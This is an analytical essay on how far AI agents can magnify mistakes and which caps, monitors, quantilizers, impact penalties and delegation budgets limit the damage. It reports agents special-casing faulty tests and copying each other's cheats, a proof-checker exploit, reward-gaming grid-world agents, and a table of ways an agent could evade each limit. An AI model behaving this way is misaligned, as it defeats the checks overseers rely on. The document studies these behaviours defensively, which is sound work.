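In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) provides good evidence that behaviour can spread in this way, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

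Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was usually enough, and for GPT-4.1 a single accepted cheat raised its cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, 59 copied it, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Checking each agent's output may therefore keep bad work out of the product but still let the behaviour spread if other agents can read the rejected work. Vaid did not test whether removing the rejected work would help.

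To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the same kind of network can be above the threshold for one task and below it for another.

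About 21 of the 191 agents that were free to choose in each network (11%) cheated early on, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them must have started on their own. In the smaller teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who read that sentence and worked alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

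That sentence acted as a common shock because it reached every agent and created many starting points at once. Correcting the instructions would have done more than dividing the agents into segments, which would have achieved little.

Limiting how many other agents' work each agent reads might also lower the risk. If 1% of agents cheat, an agent that reads the work of six others has a 6% chance of reading at least one cheating agent's work, and one that reads the work of sixty has a 45% chance. A shared library removes any such limit. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and shared their results in one library. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake solutions spread to all the remaining open problems within 27 minutes.

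The arrangement of the network seemed to matter less. Cheating reached 34% of agents when their neighbours were chosen at random and 26% when their neighbours were also connected to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference. Warnings had a clearer effect. When the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. The timing of a warning also mattered. In a separate test, 82% of agents ignored a warning once the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

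All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would copy a mistaken payment or a leak. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If half the agents in a network behaved like that, and they were spread evenly, the branching ratio would fall by roughly half. Variety among models can therefore protect a group even if the agents prone to copying remain just as prone to it.

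### When agents react to one another

Agents can also influence one another by degrees, for example by selling a little more because others are selling. If each agent adds a share *r* of its peers' average harm to its own, each agent's harm is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *r*), as with the mistaken refunds. If each would do 10 units of harm alone, each does 20 at *r* = 0.5 and 100 at *r* = 0.9.

A cap that halves the harm each agent would do alone also halves the total harm, whatever the value of *r*. Weakening the agents' reactions helps most when those reactions are strong. Lowering *r* from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the harm per agent from 100 to 50, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts it only from 12.5 to about 11.

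This formula assumes that agents always react in proportion, without an upper limit. If a hard cap limits each agent's total harm to 30, the harm at *r* = 0.9 stops at 30 instead of climbing to 100, and it stops there even if *r* is above 1. The retailer's limit of 100 refunds per inference could not stop a loop because each new customer letter allowed 100 more. A daily limit on the agent's total refunds would have stopped it. This is one of the clearest cases where a cap on each agent protects the whole, provided that the agents can't get around it by creating more agents.

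The reactions are more dangerous if they get stronger under stress. As long as *r* is constant and the agents make independent mistakes, the multiplier raises the average harm but not its unpredictability, because the mistakes still average out across many agents. But agents might rely on one another more when they are short of time or evidence. If *r* rises from 0.1 on calm days to 0.6 on stressful ones, the harm per agent rises from about 11 to 25, and it rises for all agents together, even if each runs on a different model.

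Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that *r* rises under stress, and say that no experiment has tested this. They cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a well-known experiment on herd behaviour using language models. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the finance professionals in the original experiment. That suggests the models react fairly weakly in calm conditions. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when this was profitable. The operator's instructions can therefore change *r*, so a company could also use them to keep it low.

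Dividing the agents into groups that react only to their own members reduces this risk, but the risk falls slowly as the number of groups grows. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, 16 groups remove about four-fifths of the extra harm in bad cases, and 64 groups remove about nine-tenths. The reduction also depends on the groups coming under stress at different times, which would not happen in a market-wide panic.

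### A shock that hits every agent

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a fault in a shared model makes every agent do 100 units of harm. Nagaraj and Lee measure this kind of risk by the average harm in the worst cases. If those are the worst 2.5%, the shock makes up 1 percentage point of the 2.5, so it adds 100 × 1 / 2.5 = 40 per agent. If each agent had its own separate 1% chance of failing, the bad luck would even out as the number of agents grew:

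| Number of agents | Separate faults | Shared fault | Shared fault with a cap of 10 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 40 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 40 | 4 |

*Average harm per agent in the worst 2.5% of cases.*

The cap removes nine-tenths of the harm from a shared fault, which supports the strong claim that limits on single agents make system-wide failure less severe. But the remaining harm per agent does not shrink as more agents join, so the total keeps growing. With the cap, 10,000 agents can together do 100,000 units of harm. If a payment system can survive 300,000 units, the cap protects it with up to 30,000 agents. Beyond that, someone has to lower the cap or limit the total.

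Using several models also reduces the harm from each fault but, unlike a cap, makes faults more frequent. If half the agents switched to an unrelated model with its own 1% chance of a fault, each fault would do half as much harm, but faults would be about twice as frequent, so the average over the worst 2.5% of cases would still be 40. However, the chance that all the agents fail together would drop from 1% to 0.01%, which is a great improvement if the system can survive the loss of half of them.

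A cap may also make an attack less attractive. Attacking a shared model costs roughly the same however many agents use it, but the attacker gains more when there are more agents. If an attack costs $1 million and yields $100 per agent, it pays off above 10,000 agents. If a cap limits the yield to $10 per agent, it pays off only above 100,000. Nagaraj and Lee suggest discouraging such attacks by making the shared model harder to break into and attackers easier to punish, but their formula implies that a cap would also discourage them. A cap would do less to deter an attacker who wants to cause damage whatever the cost.

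### Can a cap reduce irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee nevertheless maintain that limits on blast radius do nothing about harm that is both shared and irreversible. Their own formula for that harm suggests otherwise. In their illustration, an irreversible action does 1 unit of harm. Each agent takes it with a probability of 1% in normal times and 50% during a shared fault, which has a 3% chance of occurring. The average harm per agent over the worst 5% of cases is

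1 × (0.01 + 0.49 × 0.03 / 0.05) = 0.304

The 1 at the front is the size of the action, and it multiplies everything else. Capping it at 0.1 would reduce the result to about 0.03.

Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion comes from the way they group the controls. Their model of a single agent has three: human review, "reversibility / blast-radius coverage", and prevention. They assume that only prevention affects irreversible harm. Because they group limits on blast radius with undo buttons, the limits are useless in their model wherever an undo button would be. The proof is correct, but it can't show that blast-radius limits fail, because they assumed this from the start. They acknowledge a similar weakness for human review, writing that prevention becomes partly replaceable if reviewers can sometimes block an irreversible action.

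In their example of irrevocable money transfers, each catastrophic transfer is for at least $50,000, and one occurs in about 0.6% of an agent's sessions. The average loss over the worst 1% of sessions is at least about $30,000, far above the $2,500 the company will accept. They conclude that no amount of review or reversibility is enough and that the company needs prevention. But if the company capped irrevocable transfers at $4,000 per session, the same calculation would give an average loss of at most about $2,400. The agent could still make small transfers, and the loss would be acceptable as long as other losses were minor.

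Elsewhere, Nagaraj and Lee count such a cap as prevention, which in their model of events over time means cutting off the largest irreversible harms. Their main practical example is a trading firm that blocks orders above a certain size before they reach the exchange, the kind of limit that Knight Capital had failed to connect. The disagreement is therefore largely about words. Unlike a plan to repair the damage afterwards, a limit that the system enforces before an action can reduce irreversible harm.

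Their stricter view does hold for harm that happens all at once, such as the deletion of a database. Other irreversible harm accumulates, so limiting each agent can reduce it. For example, a leak of customer records can't be undone, but an agent that can export only 100 records can't leak two million.

### Why monitoring can come too late

Nagaraj and Lee's argument about monitoring is more convincing. A monitor has to notice a problem and then stop the agent, and both steps take time. If an irreversible action takes effect instantly, the monitor learns of it only when the harm is done. When such actions occur at random at a constant rate *h*, the chance of at least one during a period *T* is

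1 − e^(−*hT*)

If an event happens on average once per thousand days, the chance of at least one in a year is 31%, whether the company has one monitor or a hundred. Halving the rate, perhaps by taking the necessary permission away from half of the company's agents, would lower that chance to 17%.

Even when there is enough time to react, adding monitors may help less than expected, because monitors that read the same log share its errors. If half the variance of each monitor's error is shared, combining five monitors reduces the error variance by 40% compared with a single monitor, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. Monitors may also share a blind spot. If they all count deleted files without checking which ones, they will miss an agent that switches from deleting temporary files to deleting important ones but deletes no more than usual.

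The argument assumes that stopping an agent never changes how often irreversible actions occur. That assumption is too strict when there are warning signs, such as the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored. Monitoring can also limit how many agents do irreversible harm, even if it can't prevent the first case. Suppose a faulty update would make 1,000 agents delete their files at random moments over the next ten hours. If a monitor notices the first deletion and stops all the agents within six minutes, only about 10 will have deleted anything. The chance of at least one deletion is the same, but the harm is 99% smaller. The monitor would not help if all 1,000 agents acted in the same second.

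Nagaraj and Lee recommend changing the action itself, for example by adding a waiting period before a payment becomes final. Suppose a monitor checks an agent every 10 seconds, needs three checks to be confident that something is wrong, and takes another 20 seconds to stop the agent. Their formula for the average delay adds half a checking interval, three full intervals and the stopping time, which comes to about 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 seconds. A payment that becomes final immediately would already be lost, but a two-minute wait usually leaves time to cancel it. They classify the waiting period as prevention because it changes what the agent can do.

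A speed limit also gives a monitor time to act when harm accumulates step by step. An agent that can export two million customer records in one step will finish long before the monitor can stop it at 55 seconds, while an agent limited to 100 records a minute will have exported about 92. But if a shared fault affects 1,000 of these limited agents at once, together they will leak about 92,000 records before the monitor stops them.

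## In what units could an AI agent's amplification be limited?

No single number measures how far an AI agent can magnify a mistake. Limits on money, records or people contacted restrict what the agent can reach, and a speed limit reduces how much can go wrong before someone checks. An agent can stay within any one of these limits and still cause harm that the limit doesn't count, so a deployer needs several limits, each covering the agent's total as well as each action. Researchers have also tried to build restraint into how an agent chooses its actions. This avoids some of the counting, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small games.

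### Probability, severity and blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee estimate an agent's expected harm by multiplying three factors:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The formula introduced earlier, 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, gives the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps before review, when each step has a chance *h* of harm. With *h* = 0.001, the probability is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. This is slightly less than double because a run with two or more harmful actions counts only once. The average number of harmful actions per run exactly doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when *h* is small. That could happen if early errors made later ones more likely, but their formula assumes that *h* stays the same.

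Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the company can't recover. The recoverable share is the probability of noticing the problem in time multiplied by the probability of then repairing it. Suppose the retailer that issued mistaken kettle refunds notices 80% of bad payments in time and recovers the money in half of those cases. It recovers 40% overall, so a mistaken $40 refund costs it $24 on average. If one mistake can reach 10,000 customers and the agent takes 100 steps between reviews, the expected harm is 0.095 × $24 × 10,000, or about $23,000.

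Different limits reduce different factors. Fewer steps between reviews lower the probability, a waiting period before payment lowers the severity, and a cap on accounts lowers the blast radius. In this example, halving the steps roughly halves the expected harm, and a cap of 100 accounts cuts it to about $230.

### Why all three factors rise during an attack

If a deployer estimates each factor from its records and multiplies the averages, the result will be too low when the factors rise together. An attack raises all three because the attacker induces the agent to take harmful actions, hides the evidence staff need to notice and repair them, and activates dormant permissions.

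Suppose an attack occurs on one day in ten and triples each of the three factors. Each factor then averages 1.2 times its calm level, and multiplying the three averages gives 1.2³, or about 1.7 times the calm level of harm. But on the day of the attack the harm is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the calm level, so the true average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 27 = 3.6, about 2.1 times the estimate. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses different illustrative numbers, happens to give the same ratio. Attacks occurred in only 3% of its episodes but in 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

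A limit that holds during the attack prevents this multiplication. If the blast radius can't rise above its calm level, harm on the day of the attack is 9 times the calm level and the average falls from 3.6 to 1.8. A limit that the agent enforces on itself may fail, because whoever controls the agent can switch the limit off.

### Seven units and how to get around them

An agent that has learned to finish its task may find another route when a limit blocks one, even if it has no bad intentions. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the problem and explains that the adversarial form may not appear until the system searching for solutions is powerful. A limit that holds in tests with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one.

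| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | How an agent could comply and still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, refunds and trades | Leaks, deletions and false statements | Change a supplier's bank details, so that staff send the money |
| Records changed | Bulk deletion or corruption | Copying, and the importance of each record | Change one price list that every shop uses |
| People contacted | Spam and mass persuasion | Who the people are and what they do next | Write to one address that forwards to thousands |
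| Calls per minute | Speed | The effect of each call | Put 10,000 refunds into one batch call |
| Number of subagents | Parallel work and delegation | What each subagent may do | Start ordinary scripts, which don't count as agents |
| Computing power | Long or heavy work | Cheap, destructive commands | Delete a database with one line of code |
| Share of irreversible actions | Harm that nobody can undo | The size of that harm | Add harmless actions to lower the share |

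Computing power is the weakest of the seven units for this purpose. It is easy to meter, but an agent may need far more of it to summarise 10,000 documents than to delete them. It is better for limiting how long an agent can operate or how many copies a company can run.

A limit on calls per minute gives people time to react, but the total number of calls also depends on how long the agent runs. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how long the company's coding agent worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration exceeded by only one stretch of work in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Under a fixed limit of ten calls a minute, that would raise the maximum from about 250 calls to 450. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful call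 rises from 22% to 36%.

The same study contains a rare measurement of irreversible actions. Of 998,481 sampled tool calls by customers' agents, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. Anthropic's examples include sending an email to a customer. The figure is only a rough guide, because Claude classified the calls and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Anthropic also had to judge each call separately, since it could not reliably link a customer's calls into sessions. This approach can miss cases where reversible steps have irreversible results. For example, an agent can make a folder public and then private again, but nobody can recall the copies that strangers downloaded in between.

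A limit should apply to the number of irreversible actions, not their share of all calls. If 8 of an agent's 1,000 calls are irreversible, the share is 0.8%. The agent could meet a limit of 0.4% by making 1,000 more calls that only read files, and the 8 irreversible actions would do just as much damage.

### A ceiling on each action and on the total

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a ceiling on the size of any action that an agent may take without a person's approval. The ceiling varies with the agent and the context, so an agent that pays refunds directly gets a lower one than an agent that only drafts them for a clerk. People outside the agent's development team set and review the ceiling. It applies regardless of the agent's confidence, which is useful because a confident agent can be wrong.

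A ceiling per action can't work alone, as Citigroup's missing limit on the whole basket showed. If the retailer sets it at $50, every mistaken $40 refund still passes. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore also limit the sum of all actions within a moving window of time:

sum of action sizes in the last *Δ* hours ≤ *K*

With *K* = $2,000 and a window of 24 hours, the agent has to stop after 50 refunds. A moving window is safer than a calendar day, because an agent whose allowance resets at midnight could pay out $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. The ceiling per action is still needed, because the total alone would allow a single mistaken refund of $2,000.

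The length of the window matters too. An error that stays just under $2,000 a day could cost almost $730,000 in a year, so the retailer might add a limit of, say, $10,000 a month. An agent could also split a $500 claim into ten refunds of $50 and never need a person's approval. Adding up the payments to each customer would catch this, unless the agent also split the claim among several accounts.

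For actions that don't involve money, Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that each institution define its own severity scale and apply the same ceilings. The retailer might score suspending a customer's account as equal to $200. An agent with a $2,000 allowance could then suspend ten accounts or pay 50 refunds, and the company would be treating the two as equally bad. Nagaraj and Lee reject this kind of fixed conversion, and describe acceptable safety as a set of combinations of safeguards instead of a single score.

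If a company sets separate ceilings for money, records and messages, it doesn't have to convert them into a common unit. Separate ceilings are also easier to explain to the staff who have to set them. But an attack could reach every ceiling on the same day, so the company should check whether it could survive that.

### Choosing from the best few per cent

Counting limits apply after an agent has chosen an action. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed changing how the agent chooses. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her method, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human clerks do and how often they do it. It ranks these actions by how well they should serve the agent's goal and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. If actions tie at the cut-off, the formal definition in *On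 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their frequency in the trusted distribution.

With *q* = 0.01, the agent picks from the top 1% of actions. Each of those actions becomes at most 100 times as likely as it was among the clerks, and the rest become impossible. Each action's contribution to the expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 100, so the total expected harm is at most 1/*q* = 100 times that of the trusted distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including one that nobody thought to measure, so a quantilizer caps amplification without a unit for the harm.

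Suppose that in one conversation in a million, a clerk does something that costs the company $10 million, an average of $10 per conversation. An agent that maximises its goal might choose the disastrous action every time if it scored best. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 conversations, for an average cost of at most $1,000 per conversation. That is much better than the maximiser, but an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day could still cause one such disaster daily, on average. If the company can accept only $100 per conversation, *q* has to be at least 0.1, which makes the agent's choices closer to an ordinary clerk's.

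*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is probably safe even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. The paper also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error of the trusted distribution or decide how much risk to accept. A disaster that occurs once in a million conversations may not appear in the company's records.

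Something similar is easy to build with a language model, by having a program generate 100 answers and choose the one with the best score. This makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single attempt, so the same bound applies. But the bound is only useful if the model's ordinary answers are safe, and further training towards a goal can make them less like what people would do.

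#### What the tests found

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization in three simulated games where the stated goal differed from the real one. In one game, a hopping robot had to travel forward but received a reward for leaning forward. An agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations instead, beat the maximiser in all three games.

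Quantilizers did less well against an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two, including pinball, the only game of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The agents were small and learned from samples of human play, so the results are little guide to how well the method would work with current models. They do suggest that imitation is harder to beat than maximisation.

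The guarantee also weakens when ordinary actions have large hidden effects in both directions. Suppose half of a trader's usual trades make other people $1 million each and the other half cost them $1 million each, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful trades score best on the agent's own goal, a quantilizer may pick only those. Carey shows that imitation gives a better guarantee in this case, because an imitator also makes the trades that benefit others.

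When an agent quantilizes each action separately, the amplification can multiply across actions. If harm requires two particular actions in a row and *q* = 0.01 for each, the pair can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. For three actions, the factor is a million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and provides an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails if, for example, one step disables an alarm and a later one deletes the files.

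MIRI also considers whether a quantilizer might hand its task to another agent that maximises without restraint. It would avoid this if such a hand-off were very unlikely under the trusted distribution. The argument was reasonable in 2015, when almost no office worker delegated work to an AI agent. Records of office work from 2026 would contain many hand-offs to AI agents, so a quantilizer based on them might not avoid delegating.

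### Penalties for side effects

A quantilizer limits harm without measuring it. An impact penalty measures how much the agent has changed the world and subtracts that from its reward:

total reward = task reward − *β* × impact

The number *β* sets how heavily impact counts. In a standard example, an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, because breaking it saves only a second, but an agent making an omelette should still break the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent the omelette, while a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough. But a penalty isn't a cap, because a large enough reward also outweighs serious damage.

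Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed how much depends on the definition of impact. If impact means only that the agent can no longer return to an earlier state, breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. In its simplest form, *R* is 1 if the agent can still get to a state and 0 if it can't:

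impact = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises an agent for any change in how well it could achieve a set of other goals it might have had.

The baseline is the state that the agent's world is compared with, and a bad choice produces strange behaviour. In one test world, a sushi dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish away, because eating it would change the world permanently. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it often saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The researchers avoided both problems by using as the baseline what would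 have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step only. With that baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in all three of the main test worlds.

These were tiny grid worlds, and the researchers chose *β* for each by checking which value scored best on the designer's true goal. A company could not do that for a goal it had failed to write down. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible in much larger environments. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli applied attainable utility penalties to a larger game, SafeLife, and reduced side effects using a single randomly generated goal. That made the method more practical, but a company's computer systems are far more varied than a game.

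Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's database is in a similar position.

Relative reachability has another weakness for bulk actions. Suppose a room contains 100 vases and each combination of whole and broken vases is a separate state. Breaking the first vase puts half of all combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125. After ten vases, breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001 in total. The penalty would therefore give an agent that had already deleted ten customer records almost no reason to spare the rest. Giving some states more weight, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, might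 help. Attainable utility does better if the set of other goals includes one for each vase, because every broken vase then adds the same amount to the penalty.

### Legal ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators limit agency, a property of the AI system itself. They break agency into three parts: how rigidly the system sticks to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators could set maximum levels for particular industries and a ceiling for all systems, much as they limit car emissions.

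Researchers would train probes, simple programs that estimate a property from the model's internal activity, to measure each kind of agency. They would also use the probes to adjust each kind with a slider from −1 to 1. Boddy and Joseph expect probes to be harder to deceive than a test of the model's answers. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age or education. But Boddy and Joseph report no experiment on agency, and they acknowledge that the approach needs testing across different kinds of agents.

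Even an accurate measurement of agency would be a poor guide to amplification. The refund agent could pay 10,000 customers without rigid preferences or unusual persistence, because its damage comes from one mistaken inference and a broad permission. A very persistent agent that can only read public web pages may do less harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, lower agency might reduce the probability of a harmful action or lead the agent to ask for help sooner, but it would not change the blast radius.

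Developers could also add persistence outside the model, with a few lines of code that restart it every time it stops and tell it to try again. The probes might give a low reading at each restart while the whole system works on the same goal for a week. A legal ceiling would therefore have to cover the whole system, and regulators would need access to the model's internals. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine could remove the slider.

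The proposal may still be useful for other dangers, such as an agent that resists shutdown. For amplification, limits on permissions and totals are easier to check and more closely related to the damage.

### One message

A single message is the hardest thing to limit, because most of its effect comes from whoever acts on it. Suppose the retailer's agent emails one journalist and falsely claims that a popular kettle can catch fire. The agent has spent no money, changed no records and started no subagents. It has contacted one person, using one tool call and almost no computing power. If the journalist publishes the story, thousands of customers may demand refunds and the manufacturer may lose its largest contract.

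Counting irreversible actions helps a little, since nobody can unsend the email. But a routine note about a delivery date is also irreversible and would count the same. The company could limit all emails, but that would mostly stop useful ones.

Past averages are also a poor guide. Suppose 999 messages in 1,000 have no wider effect, and one causes 10,000 customers to claim $40 each. The average harm is $400 per message, or $40,000 a day for an agent that sends 100 messages a day. But about nine days in ten pass without harm, so a manager who looked at a typical week's records might conclude that the messages were harmless.

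A company can measure a message by what its recipient can do. If the agent writes to a payments clerk who can transfer up to $50,000, the system could treat the message as a possible $50,000 payment and require approval. This works for a few powerful recipients inside the company, as long as most messages to them aren't routine. Nobody knows the right figure for an outside reader, such as the journalist.

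Limits at the receiving end are often more practical. If the clerk has to confirm every change of bank details by phoning a number already on file, a false message causes one wasted call instead of a lost payment. The clerk's employer can impose that rule without knowing who or what wrote the message. The employer can't impose rules on customers who read the journalist's story, so it has to check the content of public statements before the agent sends them.

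## Can a limit hold when agents delegate, multiply or act together?

Limiting each agent limits a group only if someone counts the group's total at a point that no agent can avoid. Without that count, an owner can multiply any allowance by starting more agents. Software can stop an agent from delegating more power than it has, but the most detailed design for this covers a single chain of agents rather than many working in parallel. Payment protocols already include running totals, though each total applies to one authorisation, not to everything a customer's agents spend.

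### A thousand agents within their limits

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and lets each pay out $100 a day. Together they can pay out $100,000 a day. No agent's log shows more than $100 in a day, so checking the logs one by one reveals no breach. The banks that dealt with Archegos had a similar problem, since each saw only its own part of the firm's position.

Dividing a safe total among the agents in advance does not work well. If the company can afford to lose $20,000 a day, each of the 1,000 agents gets $20, which is too little for a single $40 refund. A shared pool is more practical. Each agent may still spend up to $100, but every payment also reduces the pool of $20,000, and payments stop when it is empty. The company still needs the limit on each agent, because without it one faulty agent could empty the pool and block the other 999.

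The counter for a shared budget has to check the balance and deduct the payment in one step. If the budget holds $100 and two agents check it at the same moment, each may see enough money to spend $100, and together they spend $200. Dakota, which offers payment software, warns developers that the remaining budget it reports is only advisory, because another payment may use it up first. Dakota enforces the limit with a check when a payment arrives.

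### Permissions that can only shrink

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, sets out a way to stop agents from gaining power by delegating. Every action passes through a gateway outside the model, and the gateway keeps the accounts, so a manipulated agent can't raise its own limits.

The system records which resources each agent may use, which types of action it may take and which classes of data it may see. A subagent gets only the permissions recorded for both its parent and its own role. The system also lists forbidden combinations of actions. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file may not then send an email outside the company, even if it has permission for each action separately. A subagent inherits all its parent's prohibitions and may receive more.

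*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a subagent gets only the resources its subtask requires. Applying either rule requires a way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. "Read these ten files" is clearly narrower than "read all files", but neither editing a price list nor reading customer records is obviously narrower than the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), another delegation framework, leaves each field of use to define how its permissions are ordered.

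Muruaga also gives each agent six ceilings, which may fall but never rise from one agent to the next. They cover the length of the delegation chain, total blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across different domains, and computing cost. The proof deals with the blast-radius budget described earlier, from which the gateway deducts a resource's score before an agent uses that resource. An agent's reach consists of the resources that it may use and can still afford:

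reach = permitted resources with a score of at most (ceiling − budget already spent)

The default score gives 40% weight to how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% to how hard the damage would be to undo, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer record 0.72, an outside email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

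Suppose agent A delegates to agent B, which delegates to agent C. Each ceiling is 70% of the one before, which is Muruaga's default. A and B each change one calendar entry before they delegate:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Spending on its account at the start | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Budget left at the start | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Permitted resources | All five | Calendar, documents, customer records | Calendar, documents |
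| Reach at the start | All five | Calendar, documents | Calendar |

B has permission to use customer records, but each one requires 0.72 and B has only 0.56 left. C has permission to edit documents but has only enough left for calendar entries.

Muruaga proves that a subagent's reach never exceeds its parent's. The subagent can use only resources that its parent is permitted to use. Its spending ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and everything its parent has already spent counts against that ceiling, so it starts with no more budget left than its parent has. The same argument applies at each further hand-off, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

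This remains true only if the accounts stay up to date. If A opens a customer record just after starting B, A has only 0.14 left, while B still has 0.56, four times as much as its parent. The gateway could prevent this by also charging A's new spending to B, but that would put B's account at 0.86, above its ceiling of 0.70, and B would have to stop mid-task.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof works with any scores, as long as the same scores apply to every agent in the chain. If someone scored the production database at 0.01 by mistake, an agent with a ceiling of 1.00 could use it 100 times, and the theorem would still hold. The theorem guarantees that a subagent is no more dangerous than its parent, but the parent may already be very dangerous.

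The scores also depend on the resource, regardless of the amount involved. A $40 refund and a $40,000 refund through the same tool would use the same share of the budget, so the choice of unit matters here as much as it does for a single agent. Muruaga leaves such details to other software.

A bigger gap is that *Bounded Agents* has no rule for sharing a budget among siblings, meaning subagents with the same parent. If A starts ten agents like B, each has a budget of 0.56, so together they could use 5.6, although A began with only 1.00. Each of the ten chains still obeys the theorem, because the theorem compares a parent with one child at a time.

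The default reduction of 30% per hand-off does little to prevent this. Leaving aside money already spent, each hand-off multiplies the combined ceiling by 0.7 times the number of subagents per parent. After three hand-offs, the ceiling is 2.7 times the original with two subagents per parent and 343 times the original with ten. The total stays within the original ceiling only if a parent with ten subagents gives each at most a tenth of its budget, or if all of them draw on one counter. A fixed division is simpler but leaves money with agents that don't need it, while a shared counter has to handle every action in the group.

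The budget and the forbidden combinations apply only within one session. A job that continues in a second session gets a new account, and Muruaga lists attacks that span several sessions as a limitation.

His tests support the design within these boundaries. In 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hand-offs, the system allowed or blocked every action as intended. He also ran 609 tests that simulated an attacker controlling the model by inserting the attacker's command into an agent's work. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. Of all the attacks, 18 still worked, 14 of them because the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task. But he tested delegation only in chains, so the results provide no evidence about agents working in parallel.

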